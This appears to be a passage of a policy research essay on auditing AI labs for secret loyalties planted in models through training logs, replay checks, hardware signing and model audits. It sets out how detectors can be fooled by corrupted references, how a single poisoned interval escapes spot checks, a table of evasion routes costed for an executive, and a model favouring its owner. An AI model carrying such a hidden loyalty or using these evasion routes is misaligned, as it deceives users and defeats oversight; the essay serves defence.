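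Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours in total, using a model with 168 million weights. On the test day, the GPU alternated between inference and hidden training. The detector found all 188 hidden episodes that Kimpson scored, usually within about three seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of which was idle time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

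The comparison depends on the reference recording, which the auditor has to make on the lab's own chips. Kimpson tested what happens when this recording is flawed. If it was missing a type of declared work, the detector usually raised alarms almost continuously while that work ran. This is a nuisance, but the auditor would at least know there was a problem.

A corrupted reference can make the detector fail without the auditor noticing. Kimpson used some of the recordings to set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of them would exceed. If an operator secretly trains a model during this stage, the training recordings have the highest scores and push the threshold up. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 of declared work made the detector miss all of the best-hidden training. The detector also raised fewer false alarms, so it would have appeared to the auditor to be working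 unusually well.

The auditor can check for a corrupted detector by running known training and seeing whether the detector flags it, but the test has to resemble the training that someone might hide. In Kimpson's experiment, the corrupted detector still detected more than 99% of undisguised training but missed the disguised run completely. It is safer to supervise the reference recordings closely enough that nobody can train during them.

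References also go out of date. In a rough check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of text generation on a single day. They flagged 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the original recording. The auditor would need recordings from several days for every type of declared work. That seems practical for machines that serve a few models to customers, but much less practical for a research cluster where people write new training code every week. No one has tested it there.

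Even a perfect reference would not distinguish the executive's job from other fine-tuning jobs, because the chips perform much the same calculations whether the invented conversations favour the executive or teach good manners. Physical measurements can show that training happened without a matching entry, or under an entry for something else. Investigators would have to learn its purpose from the data and the people involved.

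### False alarms

A method that is right almost every time can still produce more alarms than anyone can investigate. Suppose an auditor checks 20,000 honest jobs over two days, at the rate of 10,000 a day used earlier, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes 20 false alarms in two days, or about 300 a month. If one hidden job also triggered an alarm during those two days, the auditor would have to find it among 21 alarms.

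The error rates in the experiments do not apply to whole jobs. Rahman and Tajdari calculated their 3.06% rate from 30-second stretches of activity. An innocent inference job as long as the executive's overnight run would contain 650 of these stretches, and at that rate about 20 would be mistaken for training. Detectors can reduce these false alarms by waiting for repeated evidence. Kimpson's detector raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive readings look wrong.

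The number of alarms also grows with the number of chips. One GPU produced one alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, an auditor monitoring 100,000 chips would receive about 270,000 alarms a day. This estimate is crude because it relies on a single alarm from a single chip, but a detector would have to be thousands of times more reliable before people could investigate every alarm.

Combining different kinds of evidence makes more sense than raising the alarm threshold, which would reduce the workload but let more hidden jobs through. The auditor could begin with busy machines that have no entry, since a power reading is enough to identify them and the cause is often easy to establish. For machines with an entry, the auditor could require several hours of training-like activity before asking questions. An irregularity that lasted five hours on eight connected machines would deserve attention,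 unlike most brief irregularities on a single chip.

An alarm is a reason to ask questions and does not prove that anyone broke a rule. Kimpson's detector also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every change to the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in stages, first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary pause. For the overnight job, the auditor might first ask whether the eight machines were undergoing maintenance. If the lab said yes, the auditor could ask for the maintenance records and speak to the technician who did the work.

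## Checking that entries describe what really ran

Suppose the eight machines do have an entry, which reached the custodian before the job started and whose chip-hours match the meters. The log is complete, but the entry falsely describes the overnight job as routine fine-tuning on customer-service conversations. The engineer actually trained the model on the invented conversations that favour the executive.

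Baker and colleagues point out that a lab can break a rule either by declaring something false or by truthfully declaring something forbidden and hoping that nobody notices. To catch a false declaration, the custodian can repeat part of the training on a machine it trusts and compare the results. Alternatively, the hardware can produce and sign the entries, so that the lab's administrators no longer write them.

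### Shavit's 2023 scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a check of this kind for governments that want to know whether a company or a rival state has broken rules on very large training runs. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware (low-level software on the chip) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The timing is random so that the lab can't swap in fake weights just before a copy.
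2. The firmware hashes the copy. It then stores the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. If it sends the hash, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges it.
3. The lab keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints from along the way.
4. Inspectors visit a random sample of the lab's chips, collect the hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one.
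5. On a cluster that both sides trust, they repeat parts of the transcript to test whether it leads to the recorded weights.

In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. At that rate, the 64 chips in the overnight job would have a 76% chance of producing at least one snapshot. But inspectors who visited 1,000 of the lab's 100,000 chips would have about a 1.4% chance of finding one. If the chips sent their hashes straight to a custodian, inspectors would not need to visit them. Shavit says the scheme does not apply to small-scale training, which would include this job.

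Rerunning the transcript was the least developed step in Shavit's proposal. Shavit adapted it from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues in which a checker reruns a few segments of training and compares the weights. Other researchers soon forged transcripts that passed this check. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, because the lab knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than it spent on the training. The paper leaves this problem open but suggests some ways to make forgery harder. The lab could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it does not yet know what weights a snapshot will record. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

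### How a spot check works

Later researchers have mostly worked on the rerunning step. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a recent version for checking scientists' training runs. Adapted to the job log, with the overnight job divided into 13 intervals of 25 minutes, it would go like this:

1. At the end of each interval, the lab saves a checkpoint and sends the custodian a commitment to it, along with one for the data used in that interval. The checkpoint has to include the training software's internal state, or nobody could resume from it exactly.
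2. After the job has finished and the last commitment has arrived, the custodian picks intervals at random.
3. For each one, the lab supplies the starting checkpoint, the data and the final checkpoint to a trusted machine, which checks them against the commitments.
4. The machine loads the starting checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the weights it gets with the ones the lab committed to.

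Nguyen and colleagues measure the disagreement as

error = ‖r − c‖ ÷ ‖r − b‖

where b is the weights at the beginning of the interval, c is the weights the lab claims to have reached, r is the weights the replay reached, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. A perfect replay gives 0. If the lab never did the work and submitted the starting weights again as the result, the error is 1. If the engineer trained on different data from the data in the entry, the replay will usually end up somewhere else, and the error will be well above what rounding can explain.

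The custodian must not reveal any of its choices until the lab has committed to the whole run. If it announced them during training, a lab that knew how many to expect could wait for the last one and then cheat safely. Each interval must also start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the released model. Otherwise, the lab could commit to an innocent run and release a model from a different one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not yet require this. The checkpoint lineage in the job log would already contain the hashes needed to check that the intervals connect.

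Examining summary statistics from the training run would take less computation than repeating any of it, but this did not work against outright fabrication. Nguyen and colleagues had forgers skip part of the training and fill the gap with slightly altered statistics from the part they had done. The best of three detectors distinguished fabricated runs from genuine ones only slightly better than chance.

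### How many samples are enough

If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the custodian replays s of them, chosen independently, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If a fraction f of the intervals is false, each sample misses them with probability 1 − f, and the lab goes undetected only if every sample misses. When 1% of intervals are false, 300 samples have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 samples would have a 96% chance of catching a lab that misreported 0.1% of its records, however many records there were. A custodian can therefore check an enormous run with relatively few samples, provided that the cheating is spread through it.

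Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small models. When a tenth of a run was fabricated and they replayed ten segments, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the fabricated runs would pass. Between 31% and 49% actually passed, depending on the type of model. In the worst group, 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, the checker drew no fabricated segments. In the remaining run, it drew a partly fabricated segment, but the first 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine and the tolerance was loose enough for it to pass.

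The method is much weaker when only one short interval is false. If the custodian replays s different intervals out of N, the chance of catching the false one is s/N. If the flagship model's post-training had 30,000 intervals, replaying 300 would catch a single poisoned one 1% of the time, and the custodian would have to replay 28,500 to reach 95%. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a scientist who tampers with one segment to plant a backdoor, and put the chance of detection in their own runs at 1.5% to 12%.

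This is a serious weakness for catching secret loyalties, because a company that fakes training to save money has to fake a lot of it, while an executive who secretly trains a model to be loyal to him may have to fake the records for only one night.

The custodian can improve its chances by sampling unevenly. If it replayed at least one interval from every job, it would catch an overnight job that used the wrong data throughout, since the log entries for all 13 intervals would be false. The executive could then put the invented conversations into one interval of somebody else's legitimate job, where a single sample would find them only one time in 13. The custodian could therefore replay every interval of jobs run shortly before a release. The overnight job used 347 chip-hours, which the lab's 100,000 chips get through in about 12 seconds. But a long reinforcement learning run would take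 far more computing to repeat, and an executive who planned ahead could plant the loyalty months before the release, when the custodian was only sampling.

In reinforcement learning, the model's practice answers don't exist until the job runs, so the lab could commit to them at the end of each interval. The custodian could then repeat the weight updates, but would also have to check that the answers really came from the model and the scores from the declared scorer.

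### Why an honest replay gives different numbers

An honest lab can fail an exact comparison of weight hashes, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two runs of the same training procedure on the same infrastructure produce different weights. These differences are small over a short interval but grow over millions of steps.

Replaying a training job on a different type of chip can produce results that drift away from the original, even with identical code, data and random seed, because of rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and different types of chip divide up the additions differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh,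 2024) gives an example with 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2, whose sum is almost exactly halfway between two values that a 16-bit number can represent. Their total, rounded to 16 bits, is 23.390625 when they are added in one order and 23.375 in another.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the differences completely. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each stage, which removes most discrepancies because they begin in the last digits. Two chips can still round a result differently if it lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, so the trainer records which way it rounded in those cases and the auditor copies the choice. This let them reproduce training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

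Exact replication lets the custodian compare hashes without allowing for small numerical differences. It also makes disputes easier to settle. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare the hashes at the halfway point, then keep halving whichever part contains the first disagreement. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the interval where the runs first differed. A court or regulator could then have an expert repeat only that interval. Exact replication slows the calculation and requires large rounding logs, which the lab must keep from the start because nobody can reconstruct them later.

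### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to decide how much difference to accept, but an attacker can then hide any cheating that stays within that limit. Nguyen and colleagues' method sets its own tolerance, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 for one type of image model, on a scale where 1 means the work was never done.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) get a tighter limit by comparing gradients, the numbers that determine which way the training software adjusts each weight. They run honest training on ten types of GPU and measure how far the gradients differ. They then set limits at many points across the range of differences, so that averaging cannot hide a large discrepancy in a few weights. A committee replays randomly chosen intervals of training, calculates the gradients at its own end point and at the lab's, and rejects any interval where the differences exceed the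 limits.

In the researchers' tests, the limits caught every attacked interval the committee opened. The attacks included skipping a tenth of each batch of data and, for the language models, changing one word fragment in the input. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. Without a check, the attacker changed 86 of 100 answers from Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion weights, but under OVIG the attacker changed none. When the researchers instead checked by comparing weights, as proof-of-learning does, with 2,000 training steps in each interval, the attacker succeeded every time.

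These are good results, but the attacker only changed individual answers on which the model was already nearly undecided. A secret loyalty is a broader change, and nobody in the study tried to train one into a model while staying under the limits. Most of the language-model tests also involved training only about 25 million of the model's weights. False alarms were rare but not negligible, with up to 1.1% of honest intervals rejected when limits from one dataset were reused on another.

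Su and colleagues calculated that checking a million-step training run, with the committee replaying 5% of it, would add 14.3% to the computation. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage from about 90 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. They also calculated that recording every rounding choice would require more than a thousand times as much storage as OVIG.

Replaying 5% of intervals gives a 5% chance of finding a single false interval. To compensate, Su and colleagues have the trainer pay a deposit, which it loses if caught. Under their formula, with a 5% chance of detection and the false alarm rate they assume, the payment at stake has to be roughly 21 times what the cheat hopes to gain. That might deter a cloud company tempted to cut corners. But no deposit would be 21 times the value of secretly controlling a leading AI system, so the custodian would need to replay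 far more of the jobs that matter most.

None of these methods is ready for use at a frontier lab. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof of training by replay as still needing research and development. For replay, the custodian would also need its own chips, the lab's training software and staff who can run it. Cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the data could in principle make replay unnecessary, but they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

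### Entries that the hardware signs

Replay tests an entry after somebody at the lab has written it. With hardware signing, the chip writes the entry instead. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain the usual procedure:

1. The device creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays in a protected part of the hardware, and the public key goes to the checker in advance.
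2. A protected area of the processor takes measurements, such as which firmware the device has loaded.
3. The device signs the measurements with its private key.
4. The checker uses the public key to confirm that the measurements came from that device and that nobody has changed them since.

For a training job, the measurements also have to cover the code and data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab does this. Keys in the ordinary processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded afterwards. An auditor who has the full software and data can check them against the signed record. If the engineer loaded the invented conversations, the record would contain their hash, even if the submission form listed a different dataset.

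This check relies on confidential computing. Like *Atlas*, it runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, where not even the machine's administrator can interfere with it. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version worked on only one machine at a time, while the overnight job ran on eight. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support jobs spread over several GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues list large jobs across many machines as an open research question.

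Nobody at the lab holds the private keys, but the lab may have physical access to the chips, which could let it tamper with them. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage at the instant it checks its firmware, so that the chip accepts an altered version. Nvidia did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can sign anything, which leaves the client with no guarantees. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020.

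An executive with one engineer and one administrator is a weaker attacker than a government, and would find it hard to recruit a hardware specialist without anyone noticing. For a similar reason, Petrie and Aarne think the existing protections may be good enough for regulation within a country. The protections would be stronger if the lab rented its machines, because the executive would have no physical access to them.

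Valid signatures on other jobs would not reveal an unsigned job, so the custodian would have to treat any busy chip without a signed entry as unexplained. The chip-signed certificates that Baker and colleagues describe could solve this problem if chips could not start without approved firmware. The chipmaker usually decides which firmware to approve, though it might be possible to give the checker that power.

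### A guard processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the signing out of the AI chip and into a separate guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues would seal both inside one enclosure and position the guarantee processor so that it could read the data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip. If sensors detected a break-in, the device would erase its private key and could not sign anything again. A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then scan a few processors at random and compare them with the published design.

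Some versions would also block forbidden work, but a job log needs only the signing, so it is easier to build. Petrie and Aarne say that for checking past work, tampering only has to leave visible traces, and that seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material might be enough.

The most important choice for a job log is who can update the guarantee processor's software. Petrie and colleagues describe options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states acting together. If the lab could approve updates by itself, the executive could order one that made the processor sign false entries. Updates should therefore also need the custodian's approval.

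In April 2025, FlexHEG was still mostly a design, with a prototype that measured power use. Petrie and Aarne estimated that if a chipmaker built it into new chips, those chips would replace the older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Adding a device to existing servers would be quicker, but the device might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a design in which the lab and the checker never have to trust the same processor. Devices on the cables into a data center would hash everything that enters or leaves. An optical splitter would give the lab its own copy of each message to the checker, so the lab could confirm that only the agreed hashes were going out. The checker could later demand the data behind any hash and replay the work in a separate facility. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device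 in a few months. They designed the system mainly for customer traffic. It would be less useful against the overnight job if the engineer used a model already inside the data center to write the invented conversations, because the finished dataset would never pass through the devices.

### What a passed check shows

When a replay matches, the custodian knows that the declared code and data, starting from the declared checkpoint, produced these weights, within the tolerance and for the intervals it replayed. A hardware signature supports a similar conclusion for the whole job, provided that nobody has broken the hardware. Neither can confirm everything in the entry:

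| What is wrong with the entry | Replay | Hardware signature |
|---|---|---|
| It lists an innocent dataset in place of the real one | Reveals it, if the custodian draws an affected interval | Reveals it, if the signed record covers the data |
| It lists the wrong starting checkpoint | Reveals it, if the custodian draws the first interval | Reveals it, if the signed record covers the checkpoint |
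| The job name is misleading | Does not reveal it, unless someone reads the code and data | Does not reveal it |
| The engineer used a colleague's login | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it |
| It lists the real dataset, which contains poison | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it |

The executive's best option is therefore to have the engineer enter the poisoned dataset's real hash under a dull name. Every interval the custodian replays will then match. Nguyen and colleagues caught all the poisoned runs in their tests, but only because the checker replayed them with clean data. If the scientist had declared the poisoned data, the replay would have reproduced the poisoning.

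The check at least forces the lab to keep the data until the custodian has chosen which intervals to replay. If the lab has deleted the data for a chosen interval, the replay cannot run, and the custodian will know within days.

Someone then has to judge whether the data was benign. Baker and colleagues suggest testing declared models and data on the same trusted machines that do the replaying. The Phantom Transfer experiments showed that such tests cannot yet reliably detect secret loyalties.

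## Work that would not appear in the log

An executive who knows how the log works could plan around it by running the overnight job somewhere the log does not cover, or by changing the model through something that counts as routine in the log. There are no real evasions of such a log to study, so the five gaps below, and the estimates of how hard each would be for a leader to exploit, are inferences from how labs and clusters work.

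The log can deter people even if it has gaps, but its designers should expect leaders to use any exception they have the power to grant.

### Chips outside the inventory

A lab may be able to use chips that are missing from its official list because they belong to an affiliate, a contractor or a small cloud company. A job on these chips, as on any unlisted chips, would leave no unexplained chip-hours.

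Training done outside the lab would still leave traces there. To alter the flagship model, an engineer would have to copy its weights, a very large file, out of the lab and bring the altered version back before anyone could release it. The lab's storage and network systems can record both transfers. Somebody also has to pay for the chips, so an auditor who compares the lab's spending on computing with its inventory might find an invoice for undeclared machines. The supplier would have its own copy.

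The agreement with the custodian should therefore define the inventory as every machine that loads the lab's weights, regardless of who owns the chips. Contractors who handle those weights would send their own logs. If the executive privately owned and funded the affiliate, the lab's accounts would contain no record of the work, and the file transfers would be the main remaining evidence.

### Broad or misleading descriptions

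The executive can also let the job into the log under a description like "post-training experiments", which might truthfully describe thousands of jobs a month, and hope that nobody looks closely. This leaves a lot of evidence, because the custodian has a permanent entry with the submitter's name, the starting checkpoint and the hash of the data, but it is difficult to get someone to read that entry.

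The custodian could require engineers to include a statement that it can check later, such as whether the lab intends to build on the job's output. If an engineer calls a job a throwaway test and a released model is later built on its output, software can detect the contradiction. The custodian might also choose a few jobs at random each week and ask the engineers who submitted them for an explanation. A vague but truthful description would still pass these checks unless someone read the data.

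### A changed dataset or reward inside an approved job

Someone may alter the data or reward definition of a job that colleagues approve for good reasons. If the approvers signed hashes of the exact dataset and reward definition, the custodian can automatically detect any later change because the hashes will no longer match. If the change came before approval, the hashes will match, and the only evidence of it will be in the contents of the dataset or reward definition.

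Banerjee and Aarne recommend controls that would make such changes harder to hide. The lab would record every filter and transformation it applies to a dataset, require several people to authorise modifications, and keep the data in write-once storage. It would also record which model produced each model-written example. They also suggest planting known malicious examples that the lab's filters ought to catch. If the examples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

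Poisoned training data that looks innocent would still go undetected. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper that defines the problem and proposes a research agenda, considers attacks split between pre-training and post-training, where neither part looks suspicious alone. A record of the model's lineage back to pre-training would at least let an investigator examine both parts together.

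### Changes that need no training

A company can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Most deployed models receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's conversation. An extra line in it could tell the model to favour the executive. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. The company also decides which documents the model can search and which version of the model answers each user. None of these changes involves a training job, so they would not appear in the job log.

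Changes to a model's system prompt and other deployment settings would appear in the deployment system's records rather than the training job log. The lab could hash the prompt and settings along with the weights, and send the custodian an entry whenever any of them changed. Prompts are short enough for a person to read, so they are much easier to judge than a training dataset. Instructions that reached only a few users for a few hours might still escape notice, especially if the lab controlled the software that reported the settings.

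A model can also favour its owner without being told to. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, there was no suspicious job or instruction to find, and only testing the model could have revealed the problem.

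### Exemptions for emergencies, security and classified work

Labs will ask to exempt some work from logging, and some requests will be reasonable. An engineer repairing a failed service at night may not be able to wait for a custodian. A security team may not want to reveal a weakness before fixing it, and a government will not let an ordinary auditor read about classified work. But an executive could use any of these reasons as an excuse to keep work out of the log.

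Classified work could plausibly be missing from the log. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reports in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* that the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. It also points out that every institution now positioned to evaluate government AI models is inside the executive branch, whose officials might themselves want a model loyal to them. These institutions' evaluations are classified. The foundation proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

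An exemption should let the lab withhold the contents of an entry, but the lab should still have to send the entry. For a classified job, it could send the times, the number of chips and a commitment, meaning a hash that fixes the full record without revealing it. Someone with a security clearance could later check the record against the commitment. In an emergency, the engineer could start the job at once and submit the entry within, say, 24 hours. The custodian would know how often the lab claimed exemptions and who signed them. These rules would not cover a classified cluster that no independent reader could enter, and that gap would be most dangerous if officials were part of the plot.

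### What each gap would cost a leader

These are rough estimates for a lab that has adopted the checks above:

| Gap | People needed | Extra time | Main risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips outside the inventory | An engineer and someone at the other company | Days or weeks to arrange access | Invoices and transfer records that the leader may not control |
| Misleading description | One engineer | Almost none | A permanent entry with the engineer's name |
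| Changed data or reward | Someone who can edit the data before approval | Days or weeks to prepare the examples | The stored data, for as long as the lab has to keep it |
| Hidden instructions | Someone who controls deployment | Minutes | A user or colleague who sees the text |
| Exemption | An engineer and whoever signs the exemption | Hours, or longer if officials must agree | The record of who claimed the exemption and why |

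A misleading description and a hidden instruction take the least effort, but both leave text that a suspicious investigator can read. Changing the data takes longer but is probably the better choice for a patient executive, because a well-made dataset may look harmless even to someone checking it for poisoning.

AI could reduce the number of people needed, as in Forethought's example of a chief executive who directs an AI workforce. But the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that the executive would still have to tell the AI what to do, probably in ordinary language and in some detail. The scheduler could therefore refuse any job submitted by an AI system unless the log entry linked to a stored copy of the instructions the AI was given. The executive could still plan the work with an unmonitored model, but would need another way to submit the job.

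### Testing the model and reading its data

If the executive poisons the data of an approved job and logs the job truthfully, an investigator has to find the loyalty in the finished model or in the data. Lamerton and Roger tried to find it in both places.

Researchers trained a narrow loyalty to one politician into three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open family of models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The altered models encouraged users to take extreme, harmful actions that would help the politician, but only when the user already seemed inclined to extremism. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

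The researchers then audited the models as if they knew progressively more about the loyalty:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that these can include secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what activates this loyalty, but not whom it favours.
4. The auditor knows whom it favours, but not what activates it.
5. The auditor knows both.

Five questioning techniques, including direct questions and starting the model's answer for it, found nothing at the first three levels. At the fourth, the highest success rate was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model at each level, so the exact rates are uncertain.

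Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model. Its scores did not reliably separate altered models from unaltered ones at the first four levels. At the fifth, the researchers confirmed loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three altered models. But the smallest unaltered model gave similar answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor could easily have flagged an unaltered model as altered.

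Anyone investigating a chief executive would start near the fourth level, because the likely beneficiary is obvious. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that even an investigator without a suspect would have only about 25 high-priority people to test for. The investigator would still have to guess what activates the loyalty. Testing 25 names against 200 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations per checkpoint. Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search of even a moderately broad set of possibilities would be too expensive.

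Reading the data worked better. The researchers trained three more models on data in which ordinary conversations diluted the poison. For each dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read 100 random conversations and rated how concerning each was, from 1 to 5:

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
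| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the most diluted dataset, a conversation rated 5 was about ten times as likely to be poisoned as a randomly chosen one. By comparison, the questioning techniques detected the loyalty in at most 3.3% of attempts on these three models, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

The numbers are very small, and they measure how often flagged conversations were poisoned, not how many poisoned conversations the reader missed. A sample of 100 from the first dataset would contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations on average, and probably more than half of those did not get the top rating. The poison was also blatant, since it encouraged extreme acts, and a subtler loyalty would be harder to spot. Still, one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation.

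### Why the log should preserve access to the data

A log is considerably more useful if it leads to the stored data as well as recording job times. From job times alone, an investigator would learn that the overnight job had run, but would then have to rely on questioning the finished model, an approach that worked poorly in these experiments. If the log also led to the data, the investigator could read the invented conversations, which might reveal whom the loyalty favours and when it activates. Later tests of the model could then be much better targeted.

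Storing post-training text takes little space. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations for their main models. At 5 kilobytes each, these would take up 300 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the space needed for a large model's checkpoints.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

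Questioning a finished model sometimes works. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers to direct questions from a test model with a hidden quirk, and identified the exact quirk 62% of the time. But when the researchers instructed models not to deny having a hidden goal, the auditor rarely cleared those that had none.

Auditors with access to the weights can also look inside the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of such methods varied substantially with how researchers had trained a quirk into the test model, even when the quirk was equally strong. A method that works on laboratory examples may therefore fail on a model that an executive has altered.

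Inspecting the data can also miss poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poison that survived 11 data-level defences. This makes it more important to keep old datasets, because someone may later find a better way to inspect them.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe one such method. A model told to love a particular animal had written thousands of number sequences that never mentioned the animal, yet training on such sequences can pass the preference to another model. The researchers searched for the instruction s that best explained the dataset by minimising

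average of −log p(y | x, s)

where x is a question in the dataset, y is the answer, and p is the probability that the original model would give that answer under instruction s. Their method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best of the earlier methods they tried.

A love of cats is much simpler than a secret loyalty, so the result may not carry over. But an investigator using this method would need the original model as well as the data, because they couldn't calculate p without the model. The lab should therefore keep the parent checkpoint along with the data, even if neither looks suspicious now. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists other recent techniques for finding hidden signals in datasets.

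*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* proposes five directions for research: building test models with broader loyalties, measuring existing defences against them, studying which attacks are practical, protecting the monitoring tools, and looking for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training. An attacker might corrupt the model that inspects the data, so the log should include the jobs that train monitors and filters. Research on detecting loyalties after training will help an investigator only if the lab has kept the models and data.

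### The release rule

A supporter of the log could answer much of this with a release rule that bars anyone from deploying a model, or using it in sensitive work, unless its weights trace back through the log. A lab that trained a model outside the log would then not be allowed to use it.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the lab, which has to show a complete ancestry for every model it wants to use. Any missing step blocks the release. Without the rule, the custodian would have to discover that one job is missing among perhaps 10,000 a day. If the executive's engineer had trained the model on an affiliate's chips, the resulting file, e90b in the earlier example, would have no recorded parent. The engineer could invent a job to explain it, but replaying that job would not produce the same weights.

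The custodian would also have less to read, because most jobs are experiments that never lead to a released model. The custodian could concentrate on the ancestors of models in use, including any models that generated or scored their training data. A job called "eval_cleanup" might go unnoticed among thousands of others, but it would look very odd in the flagship model's ancestry.

For the rule to work, it would need at least the following:

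1. **Checks on the machines that serve the model.** A check of the approved file would miss a swap made afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne propose regularly comparing the hashes of served models with reference hashes, ideally through a channel enforced by hardware. Suppose the altered model runs on one of 1,000 machines and the custodian checks 50 at random each day. The chance of finding it is 5% on any one day and about 79% over 30 days.
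2. **Hashes of everything that shapes the answers.** These include add-on weights, the system prompt and other settings. If the hash covers only the main weights, a hidden instruction will pass.
3. **Independent approval.** Besides approval by several people, Banerjee and Aarne want a record of who approved each deployment, what tests took place and how the model should behave. At least one approver should be outside the leadership's control.
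4. **A declared starting point.** Models trained before the log began have no recorded ancestry, so the lab would have to list them on the first day. A loyalty already present in one of them could pass to its descendants without breaking the rule.
5. **A broad definition of use.** The rule should cover models that do research inside the lab, write training data or guard its systems. Forethought's chain of secretly loyal successors could otherwise develop entirely through models that the lab never releases.

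Governments could enforce part of the rule by refusing to buy any model without a complete ancestry. That would protect some of the places where a loyal model could do the most harm. But if an executive poisoned an approved job, the resulting weights would still have a complete ancestry, so the custodian would still have to examine the data.

### Models used only in secret

The release rule fails if the executive never presents the model for release. A model on a few private machines could give advice or write code without passing through any serving system that the custodian checks. This use would leave no customer contract or deployment record. An auditor might find the machines through purchase records or a whistleblower, but could easily overlook such a small amount of computing.

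However, a secret loyalty is valuable mainly because other people trust the model, and a model they never use cannot deceive them. There is no need to hide whom a private model serves. The release rule therefore addresses much of the danger from secret loyalties, but does little about leaders who use a powerful AI system privately.

A private model could still influence a public one by writing training examples for it, and the hashes would all match. Banerjee and Aarne's requirement to record which model wrote each example would help if the lab answered honestly. If the engineer claimed that people had written the examples, the custodian might have only the text as evidence.

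## Who could hold the log and what "cannot be fired" requires

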